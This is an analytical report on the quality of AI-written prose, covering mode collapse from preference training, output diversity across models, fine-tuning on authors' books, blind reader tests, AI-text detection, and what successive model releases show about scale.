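Mode collapse can occur even if everyone does their job well. Preference training starts with people choosing between pairs of answers. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other. If 60 percent prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The strength of the penalty is usually written β.

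The best policy under these rules follows a simple formula, where p is the share of people who prefer A:

odds of writing A after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose a base model uses two synonyms equally often, and 60 percent of raters slightly prefer the first.

| Penalty β | Share of outputs with the first synonym |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

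When the penalty is weak, preference training turns a mild majority preference into a near certainty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this effect in the choice between synonyms, and shows that preference training greatly over-represents the majority's choice whenever people disagree.

The effect builds up over a text. A short story might involve twenty independent choices of this kind, which allow about a million combinations. The base model would produce each combination equally often. After training to the optimum with β at 0.1, a single combination would make up about 71 percent of the model's stories. Real training may stop before the optimum, and real choices aren't independent, but training would still concentrate the model's stories on fewer combinations.

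Raters also tend to prefer what is common, a tendency called typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that people tend to choose the answer that a base model gives the higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Training then amplifies this bias, so a metaphor that was popular in the training text can displace the others.

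Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity most. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues, who found less diversity after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, and by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in machine stories to preference data. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a study that found a major loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

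Larger models don't clearly avoid the loss of diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones, which seems to conflict with the trend Sui found. It also cites work by Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-trained models had more variety when they counted only high-quality outputs. Someone who throws away bad drafts may therefore get more usable ideas from a post-trained model than from its base version.

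### A study that ranks training above size

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimize, matters more than scale. The study counts 24 features of style, including semicolons, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in the output of 13 existing models. It divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of human text. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average departure from human frequencies was 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

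This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7. The models also differ in their post-training. The three commercial ones, from the Haiku, mini and Flash lines, are their companies' smaller products, and their sizes are undisclosed. All 13 responded to 15 expository prompts on subjects such as remote work and cryptocurrency. Mahapatra recognizes that people writing about these subjects would also use more headings than a random sample of human text contains, so part of the measured departure comes from the genre.

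Mahapatra also found no significant effect of post-training, which seems to contradict Sui. But it compared only four pairs of models, and in three of them the average departure more than doubled after post-training. The averages depend heavily on a few extreme values. In the post-trained OLMo 1B model, headings were about 2,100 times as frequent as in the human text, which accounts for more than four-fifths of that model's average. Headings were extremely rare in the human text used for the OLMo models, and the same output would have had only about 2.6 times as many headings as the human text used for the other models.

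The evidence about the training objective comes from four new models with 410 million parameters each. Mahapatra added a term to the objective that rewards spreading probability over more tokens, and varied the term's strength.

| Strength of the added term | Average frequency of features, relative to human text | Perplexity | Share of four-word runs that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.28 |
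| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.80 |

Mahapatra considers the strongest setting the best because it combines varied output with frequencies fairly close to those in human writing. But its perplexity is 16 times that of the ordinary model, an increase in loss of 2.8 nats, which is far more than any plausible increase in compute could offset. Text from a model that predicts language this badly could easily be varied without making sense, and no human readers checked whether it made sense.

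The weakest setting is more promising, since it came closest to the human frequencies and raised the loss by only 0.1 nats. But closeness to human frequencies is a poor guide to quality. The ordinary 410-million-parameter model was much closer to them than GPT-4o mini was, though it can hardly write better essays. The study shows that changing the objective can alter a small model's style, but it can't show how that effect compares with the effect of scale, because all the newly trained models were the same size.

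### Sameness across models

If different developers' models have all narrowed in the same way, a reader can't get more variety by switching between them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users. They drew 50 answers to each request from every model and reported detailed results for 25 models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

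The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers were identical. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models each wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or training on other models' output may explain the similarity, but they couldn't test either explanation.

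Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities are hard to interpret because answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar even when the ideas differ. In their tests, 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw figures suggest. Neither group of researchers collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how similar fifty people's answers would be.

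The best-known example in the original study is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to identify the metaphor in each answer. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Rarer images included a candle, a glacier and a calligrapher. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

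The rarer images came mostly from five models that often offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85 percent used the river. These models are closed, commercial and newer than any in the original study, so later training and greater scale had evidently not removed the habit. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a user can recover some of the variety missing from the default output.

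### Training a model on one author's books

The strongest evidence that later training can improve prose comes from an experiment with expert readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programs in creative writing. The writers and three language models received the same assignments, each to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The instructions contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

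In the first part of the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, received only these instructions. In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They left the original passages on which the test assignments were based out of the training data.

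The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style. An odds ratio above 1 means they favored the machine text. The ratios look more extreme than the votes because they divide the odds of choosing the machine text by the odds of choosing the human one, so the table also gives the machine's share of the votes. An asterisk marks a share calculated from the odds ratio.

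| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: machine's share | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% * | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% * | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% * | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% * | 5.42 | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both style and quality. General readers had preferred the model's prose even before fine-tuning. The reversal on style is less surprising, since the model was fine-tuned on each author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and their own reading. The reversal on quality matters more for forecasting but is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02 for the odds ratio.

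The reason seems to be that fine-tuning removed the usual machine style. Pangram identified 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram flagged more strongly, and cliché density accounted for about a sixth of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a measurable difference.

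The training needed very little text. At $25 per million training tokens, the median cost of $81 per author implies about 3 million tokens, a ten-millionth of the text on which DeepSeek-AI trained V4-Pro. Imitations of authors with more books were no better, so more data made no visible difference within this range.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases with prompting and the machine text in 62 percent after fine-tuning. The 82.7 percent majority is larger than the odds ratio implies, perhaps because the two papers combine the votes differently. The companion paper describes the same design, with 28 expert writers, 50 authors and 131 lay judges, so it isn't an independent replication, but it adds the judges' reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organization, while experts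 discussed narrative voice, imagery and the inner life of characters. This may explain why polished default prose pleased lay judges but not experts.

The experiment has limits as a test of fiction. The instructions specified the content of each passage, so the model didn't have to invent a plot, and 450 words leave little room for the contradictions that spoil longer stories. The human writers were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices. The two parts of the experiment also aren't perfectly matched, since the prompted texts involved three models and 50 authors, and the fine-tuned ones involved one model and 30 authors.

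### What this implies for scale

The book experiment changed expert opinion without making GPT-4o larger. GPT-4o must therefore already have been capable of better prose than it wrote by default, and fine-tuning on a few million tokens was enough to produce it. Scale may still have mattered, because the researchers didn't fine-tune a smaller model on the same books. A model with a tenth of the parameters might have copied an author's vocabulary without writing a convincing scene. The GPT-3 test shows that size can make a large difference while a model is still learning to write fluently.

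Pretraining at scale probably determines what a model can write, while later training strongly influences what it writes when someone simply asks for a story. Larger pretraining runs should still improve the prose gradually, but a change in post-training could improve or worsen it by more. If a developer uses ten times as much compute on the next model and keeps training it towards what most raters choose, readers could get a better-informed model that still uses the same river metaphors. A forecast based on compute alone would miss both this outcome and a sudden improvement from better post-training.

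None of these experiments tests the effect of scale in today's frontier models. The GPT-3 test did include the largest model in its series, because the company that trained the model also ran the test. Outside researchers can use only what developers make available. Sui's method needs a base model and the probabilities it assigns to existing text, and developers of closed models rarely provide either. Of the three companies' models in the book experiment, only GPT-4o could be fine-tuned through its developer's service at the time. Limited computing power also restricted Sui's comparison of genres to models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and Mahapatra's experiments to models small enough for an independent researcher to train.

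A direct test would take four sizes of one base model, give each the same four kinds of post-training, and have experts compare stories by the resulting 16 models. Comparing every pair of models 100 times would take 12,000 judgments. At the $7.50 per judgment of writing quality that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts, a developer that already has the models would pay about $90,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training large models.

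## Blind comparisons of machine and human writing

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Researchers may ask readers to guess who wrote a text, rate its quality, or both, since readers can correctly identify a text as machine-written and still rate it highly.

Results often appear years after readers saw the texts, so a new publication can describe an old model. Ordering the tests by model is therefore more useful than ordering them by publication date.

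### Results by model

Ordinary readers' accuracy was already close to chance when they tried to tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues in which people couldn't reliably tell machine stories from human ones either.

In a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, non-expert readers saw real poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Creamer reports in *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans* that the readers preferred the imitations and were more likely to judge the imitations human-written than the real poems.

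Judges have more to go on in a conversation because they can choose the questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) cites a large online experiment, Human or Not, in which questioners were right 60 percent of the time. But people who only read transcripts judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams compared the quality of stories by 12 chatbots and five creative writing students. Each chatbot wrote five stories and each student wrote one, all describing a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Ten student raters scored the stories without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 averaged 80 points out of 100 and the human writers 70, but there were so few ratings, and the human scores varied so widely, that chance could explain the gap. The human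 writers scored slightly higher on originality, with 8.0 out of 10 to GPT-4's 7.6.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog in August 2025. He and three other authors each contributed a story of about 350 words, and ChatGPT wrote four more. Visitors couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the machine stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence had run the experiment two years earlier and concluded that the human authors still did better, as Brandywine Books' *Fiction Throwdown* notes. Lawrence (2025) withheld the authors' individual scores this time to avoid embarrassing those who had done worse than ChatGPT.

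A larger collection of stories gave a result less favorable to the machine. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave ChatGPT and 100 students similar prompts and collected 100 stories from ChatGPT and 100 from the students. The 380 readers found the two sets equally novel and entertaining, but were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories.

Two other studies seem to contradict each other. *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) found that the public couldn't identify ChatGPT's short stories. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found five readers whose majority vote on whether a text was machine-written was almost always right.

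| Model | Text | Readers | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models before ChatGPT | Stories | Untrained readers | Couldn't reliably identify the author | Clark and colleagues |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Poems in the style of ten poets | Non-experts | Preferred the machine poems and more often thought them human | Porter and Machery |
| ChatGPT | 100 short stories | 380 people | Equally entertaining, but less absorbing | Appel and colleagues |
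| GPT-4 | Transcripts of conversations | People who took no part in them | Judged GPT-4 human more often than real people | *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* |
| GPT-4, Claude 1.2 and ten others | Comic stories, 379 words on average | 10 creative writing students | GPT-4 80, Claude 74, human writers 70 | Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams |
| "ChatGPT 4.0" | Three stories of about five minutes | 1,682 raters and 905 guessers | Preferred the machine stories; 40% and 52% of guesses correct | Sears and Weisberg |
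| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | Articles under 1,000 words | Five frequent chatbot users | Majority wrong about 1 article in 300 | Russell and colleagues |
| ChatGPT in August 2025 | Four stories of about 350 words | Blog visitors | Couldn't reliably identify the machine stories, but preferred them | Lawrence |

Newer models don't steadily do better in these tests, and they have little room to improve on detection once readers are guessing. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence* describes the same pattern in earlier research, where people could detect text and other material from early models but often did no better than chance with newer ones. Accuracy can fall below 50 percent because readers have the wrong idea of what machine writing looks like, but this doesn't mean that the prose has improved further.

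### The Villanova study

Sears and Weisberg of Villanova University used three human-written stories published in literary journals or a story collection. ChatGPT wrote three more to match. In the first experiment, 1,682 people each read one of the six stories. The researchers told some readers truthfully whether a person or an AI had written their story, and misled the rest.

Readers rated the machine stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement than the human ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). The 1,498 raters in an earlier version of the paper also preferred the machine stories.

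In the other two experiments, each participant read one human story and one machine story on the same theme and guessed which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* reports that 39.93 percent of guesses were correct in the second experiment, which had 424 participants, and 51.97 percent in the third, which had 481. Sears and Weisberg found no general evidence that people could tell the stories apart.

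The first of these figures, 40 percent, is surprisingly low. If 424 people each guessed at random, between 45 and 55 percent would normally be right. The result suggests that readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The Indian Express reports that people who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong, which makes sense if they preferred the machine story and assumed that the better story must be the human one.

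The researchers ran the third experiment months later, when more people had come across AI writing. Participants' higher accuracy could mean that the public had begun to learn the signs of machine-written text, but the two experiments had different participants, so it is hard to be sure.

Weisberg attributes the preference to the clarity of ChatGPT's stories. They usually stated their main message outright, whereas the human stories left readers to work it out from what the characters said and did. Lay judges also valued flow and clarity in the experiments that fine-tuned models on authors' books. A literary journal may choose a story partly because it demands effort from the reader, so published fiction isn't necessarily hard to beat if the judges want an easy read.

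A bigger weakness is the small number of stories. With 1,682 readers, the average ratings for these six stories are fairly precise, but three stories can't represent human fiction. If one of the human stories was unusually difficult, it would have lowered a third of the human ratings. Appel and colleagues used 200 stories and found that readers were less absorbed in the machine ones, even though the human authors were students rather than published writers.

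The model was also old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026. The Indian Express calls it ChatGPT 4.0, presumably meaning GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced several times. The study is good evidence that an early model could please ordinary readers with a short story, but it doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

### Readers who often write with chatbots

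Russell and colleagues tested nine people on non-fiction articles. Half the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers received no feedback on their answers.

Four of the nine readers rarely used chatbots or didn't use them for writing. They identified 57 percent of the machine articles but also called about 52 percent of the human articles machine-written, so they were barely better than chance. They still rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

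The other five often used chatbots for writing tasks such as editing. They judged five batches of 60 articles. For the last batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the signs these readers looked for and told it to avoid them.

| Machine articles | Average share detected by each of the five | Share detected by the majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% |
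| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the signs | 74% | 100% |

The majority never mistook a human article for a machine one. The lower individual figures for o1-pro come mostly from one reader, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. This reader caught 17 percent of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, while the other four averaged 95 and 93 percent. Someone who had been reliable before could therefore miss every disguised article from a newer model.

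These five readers weren't typical of people who use chatbots a lot. One had stood out in a first trial. To find more, the researchers recruited ten frequent chatbot users with professional experience of writing or editing and gave them five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Only five of the ten got at least four right, and one of those five then failed a longer test, so frequent use evidently doesn't make everyone a good detector. But selection alone can't explain the panel's accuracy, because the panel made only one mistake on the 240 articles in the four later batches.

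The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent. They noticed that people writing news repeat the word "says", while models use alternatives such as "notes". One reader noticed recurring names. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 percent of the Claude ones. The less experienced readers wrongly took unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, and correct grammar as a sign of a human author.

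### How both results can be true

Sears and Weisberg measured the average ability of the public, while Russell and colleagues looked for the best readers they could find. An average near 50 percent can hide a small group of very good detectors. If one person in 20 were right 95 percent of the time and everyone else guessed, the overall accuracy would be 52 percent, about the same as in the third Villanova experiment. The Villanova data partly fit this explanation, since people who reported more expertise with AI were better at identifying the stories, though those who reported expertise in fiction were not.

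Taking a majority vote also improves accuracy, but it helps skilled readers much more than readers who are almost guessing. If five readers make their mistakes independently, a majority vote raises accuracy from 90 percent to 99 percent when each reader is right 90 percent of the time, but only from 52 percent to about 54 percent when each is right 52 percent of the time.

The tasks differed too. The Villanova readers saw a single pair of stories, whereas Russell's readers saw 60 articles in each batch and had more chance to notice a recurring name or a stock ending. News articles also contain expert quotations, which models tended to write in the same style as the rest of the article. Fiction may offer fewer clues of this kind. Russell and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 human stories from Reddit and 30 machine-written ones, and the less experienced readers identified 62.5 percent of the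 machine stories. But many of the clues were superficial, such as human authors writing in capitals or shortening "you" to "u".

Readers can recognize machine prose without disliking it. The readers in Russell's study often complained that the machine articles were safe and unsurprising, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate quality. Predictable prose may not bother someone who wants a clear summary.

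### The effect of author labels

Readers judge the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In the Villanova study, a human label raised ratings by about 3 percent, according to Il Foglio. The machine stories' 6 percent advantage was larger. If the two effects are additive, a correctly labeled machine story would still score about 3 percent higher than a correctly labeled human story.

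Other experiments found a larger penalty. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that telling readers AI had written a text lowered their ratings by 6.2 percent on average. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, which appears to cover the same research, reports that the penalty applied to both poems and stories, and that changing the narrator, tone or type of character didn't consistently reduce it. A separate study, described in University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), also found that readers rated stories poorly if they thought AI had written them, whether or not it had.

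Replacing human judges with language models doesn't remove the bias caused by authorship labels. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested 556 people and 13 models on texts by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, and found that both the people and the models favored texts labeled as human-written.

A label can also widen or narrow the gap in how readers respond to human and machine stories. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* measured how much empathy people felt for stories by humans and by ChatGPT. In one comparison, the ChatGPT stories came from an existing collection, while in the other ChatGPT wrote a new one in response to the reader's own story.

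| Machine story | Author hidden: human | Author hidden: ChatGPT | Author shown: human | Author shown: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an existing collection | 4.01 | 3.83 | 4.10 | 3.61 |
| Written in response to the reader's story | 3.96 | 4.30 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

ChatGPT had a clear lead when it responded to the reader's own story and the reader didn't know who wrote the response. When readers knew, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

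Labels can affect even blind tests, because readers may guess who wrote a story. Someone who suspects that a machine wrote it may mark it down, and this is more likely if the test also asks who wrote it, as Lawrence's did. As people get better at recognizing machine writing, their ratings could fall even if the stories haven't changed.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In 2026, readers online claimed that three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated. Digital Trends reports that an AI detector supported the claims, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. The accusations and the detector's result don't establish that AI wrote any of the stories or that any of the writers used it.

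Some of the suspicion came from style. Liberal England quotes a critic's list of signs of machine writing in connection with one of the stories, "The Serpent in the Grove". The list includes frequent references to sweetness and quiet, groups of three phrases, missing articles, and violent images that leave no vivid impression. But human authors can write like this too, and some may have picked up the habits from reading machine text.

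A flag from a detector is also weaker evidence than the detector's accuracy suggests. In tests by Russell and colleagues, the detector Pangram caught 98 percent of machine articles and wrongly flagged 2 percent of human ones. Suppose a detector with the same error rates checks 1,000 stories, of which 50 are machine-written. It will correctly flag 49, but also 19 of the 950 human stories, so more than a quarter of the stories it flags will have been written by people. The error rates could be quite different for literary fiction from around the world, since the tests used only American journalism. And if a detector responds to the same features of style that made readers suspicious, its result adds little evidence beyond their suspicion.

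Even an author's confession to using a model would reveal little about how well the model writes unaided, because the author could have generated dozens of drafts, chosen the best and rewritten much of it. The dispute is better evidence about how well readers can recognize machine writing, because prize judges, the public and a publisher with access to detection tools could not settle who had written a short story.

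### Why the next model's results are hard to predict

Penn Engineering describes a large study which found that people can learn to spot machine-generated text. A new model could therefore write better than its predecessor and still fool fewer people, if it keeps habits that readers have learned to recognize. A developer could also train a model to avoid familiar phrases, which would lower its detection rate without improving its plots or arguments.

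Two tests from 2026 show that people do somewhat better than chance at telling machine writing from human writing in some kinds of short text. Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) asks the public to identify machine-written reviews. By July 2026 it had 7,066 scored responses, with an average of 9.71 correct answers out of 15, or 65 percent. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a human or a language model had written the justification for a choice. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75 percent.

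In fiction, the more lasting signs of machine writing may be in how a story is built. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* describes a study of more than 50,000 machine-written short stories. These tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories had more moral ambiguity and handled time in more complex ways. The study analyzed the texts but did not test readers, and Sears and Weisberg's results suggest that many readers like having the theme explained. Still, these habits would be harder to edit out than an overused word, and could become more tiresome over a whole book.

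A five-minute story is too short to test this or to reveal the continuity errors that accumulate in longer fiction. Lawrence's stories were even shorter, and Russell's articles had fewer than 1,000 words.

The choice of texts can also determine the result. Köbis and Mossink found that readers couldn't distinguish machine poems from human ones when a person had picked the best machine poems, but could when the machine poems were chosen at random. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* compared ten pairs of texts. Readers saw no difference in quality in six pairs, preferred the machine text in three and preferred the human text in one. In the three pairs where readers preferred the machine text, the human text was informal and had obvious typing errors. A researcher who had used only those three pairs would have found a clear machine advantage.

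Differences between two models are also hard to attribute to scale. In Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's contest, GPT-4 scored 17 points more than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or explained how else the two models differed. The open models offer a better comparison. Koala, Vicuna and Alpaca were all 13-billion-parameter models that different groups had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama. Koala scored 60 points and Vicuna 59, while Alpaca came last of the twelve, with less than 47. OpenAssistant, which was based on a 30-billion-parameter Llama, scored 55. These averages are rough because each model wrote only five stories, but differences in fine-tuning seem to have affected the scores more than the difference in size did.

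Two products built on the same model can get different results. Microsoft said that its Bing chatbot used GPT-4, but Bing scored almost 11 points lower than ChatGPT with GPT-4. Bing's content filter deleted so many stories before they were finished that the researchers needed more than 100 attempts to get five. The raters therefore read only the Bing stories that passed the filter, which may have been tamer than the ones it deleted.

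## What successive model releases show

Commercial developers train on a far larger scale than outside researchers can, so their releases are the main public evidence about the prose of models trained at that scale. The most informative are the few in which little changed except scale.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-3 in 2020 comes closest to showing the effect of scale alone, because both were base models without post-training and their designs were nearly the same.

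| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 117 times |
| Tokens processed in training | about 210 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 times |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 160 times |
| Perplexity on the Penn Treebank | 35.8 | 20.5 | 43 percent lower |

The token count for GPT-2 follows from Epoch AI's compute estimate and the rule C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI evidently used almost all of GPT-3's extra compute to make the model larger. GPT-3 also learned from a bigger and more varied collection of text.

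The smaller versions of GPT-3 help separate the effect of size from the effect of the new text. One had 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, but OpenAI trained it on the same mixture of text as the full model. When OpenAI tested whether readers could tell machine-written news articles from human ones, readers were right 62 percent of the time with this model and 52 percent with the full GPT-3. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the increase in size alone removed about ten points of the readers' twelve-point advantage over chance.

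GPT-4's better writing is harder to attribute to scale. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 65 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, but it also gave GPT-4 extensive post-training. Either could have improved the writing.

### GPT-4.5

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the newest large models improved on their predecessors less than earlier models had. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was reportedly a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Staff reportedly found it better at language tasks but not reliably better at coding, so the smaller improvement may have had little to do with prose.

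OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. The scaling laws predict that a tenfold increase raises the probability a model assigns to the actual next token by only 5 to 7 percent, so forecasters should have expected a modest improvement.

Readers disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4. Karpathy posted unlabeled answers from both models to five prompts, and voters preferred GPT-4's answer on four. Five prompts are too few to rank two models, but the result makes a large improvement unlikely. If voters favored GPT-4.5 on 70 percent of such prompts, it would lose four or more out of five only about 3 percent of the time.

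Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the post-training of the OLMo models, wrote in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that GPT-4.5 produced slightly better prose and that, by all reports, OpenAI had fine-tuned it only lightly. The prose may be better because a larger base model learned more about good writing, or because lighter post-training left more of the base model's human-like style intact. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving GPT-4.5's base model the same post-training as a smaller model, but outsiders can't run that comparison.

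OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, and Lambert attributes the withdrawal to the model's slowness and cost. So even if scale improves prose, a developer may decide that the improvement isn't worth the cost of running the model.

Less than two weeks after GPT-4.5 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a 1,172-word story about AI and grief by an unreleased model trained for fiction, which he called "really good" at creative writing. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* reports that the novelist Jeanette Winterson found the story beautiful and moving, while Kyle Barr of Gizmodo thought the model's writing still sucked. Altman chose the story himself, so it shows roughly the best the model could do rather than its typical output. OpenAI gave no details that would show whether the model was larger or had only had different post-training.

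### GPT-5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that the company had used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on most benchmarks, which shows how much a developer can gain from post-training on tasks with checkable answers. Writing tasks seldom have checkable answers, so there was less reason to expect the model's prose to improve as well.

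When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, attributed its improvement to better pretraining and better post-training. He rejected the idea that scaling had stopped working and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen. This is evidence that pretraining was still improving models after reports in late 2024 that its gains were slowing. But better pretraining can come from better text or model design as well as more compute, and Google published neither the model's size nor its token count. Vinyals was also describing the model's general ability, not its writing specifically.

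The clearest case of a newer model writing worse is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Altman admitted the following month that OpenAI had "screwed up" its writing. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, which was still his standard after almost a year of newer models. His admission is more credible than most comments on a model's prose because an executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product.

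His explanation points to post-training priorities. A smaller base model could also have contributed, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

### The size of the Mythos models

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a class of models above its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. It sells the general version as Claude Fable and a version with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, outsiders' technical knowledge of these models is mostly guesswork, though many people assume they are much larger than Opus.

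The evidence for a larger model is indirect. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said Anthropic staff had told him that the architecture was nothing special and that Mythos was the company's largest and most capable model. Fable 5 scored 40 on a test of factual knowledge and hallucination, seven points above the previous leader. Among open-weight models, a gap like that usually comes with a difference in size, as with DeepSeek's two V4 models.

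Price is a weaker clue to model size. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of Opus. Fable 5.2 costs $40 and writes up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1. Anthropic could have achieved this with a smaller model, with more efficient computing or by accepting a lower profit.

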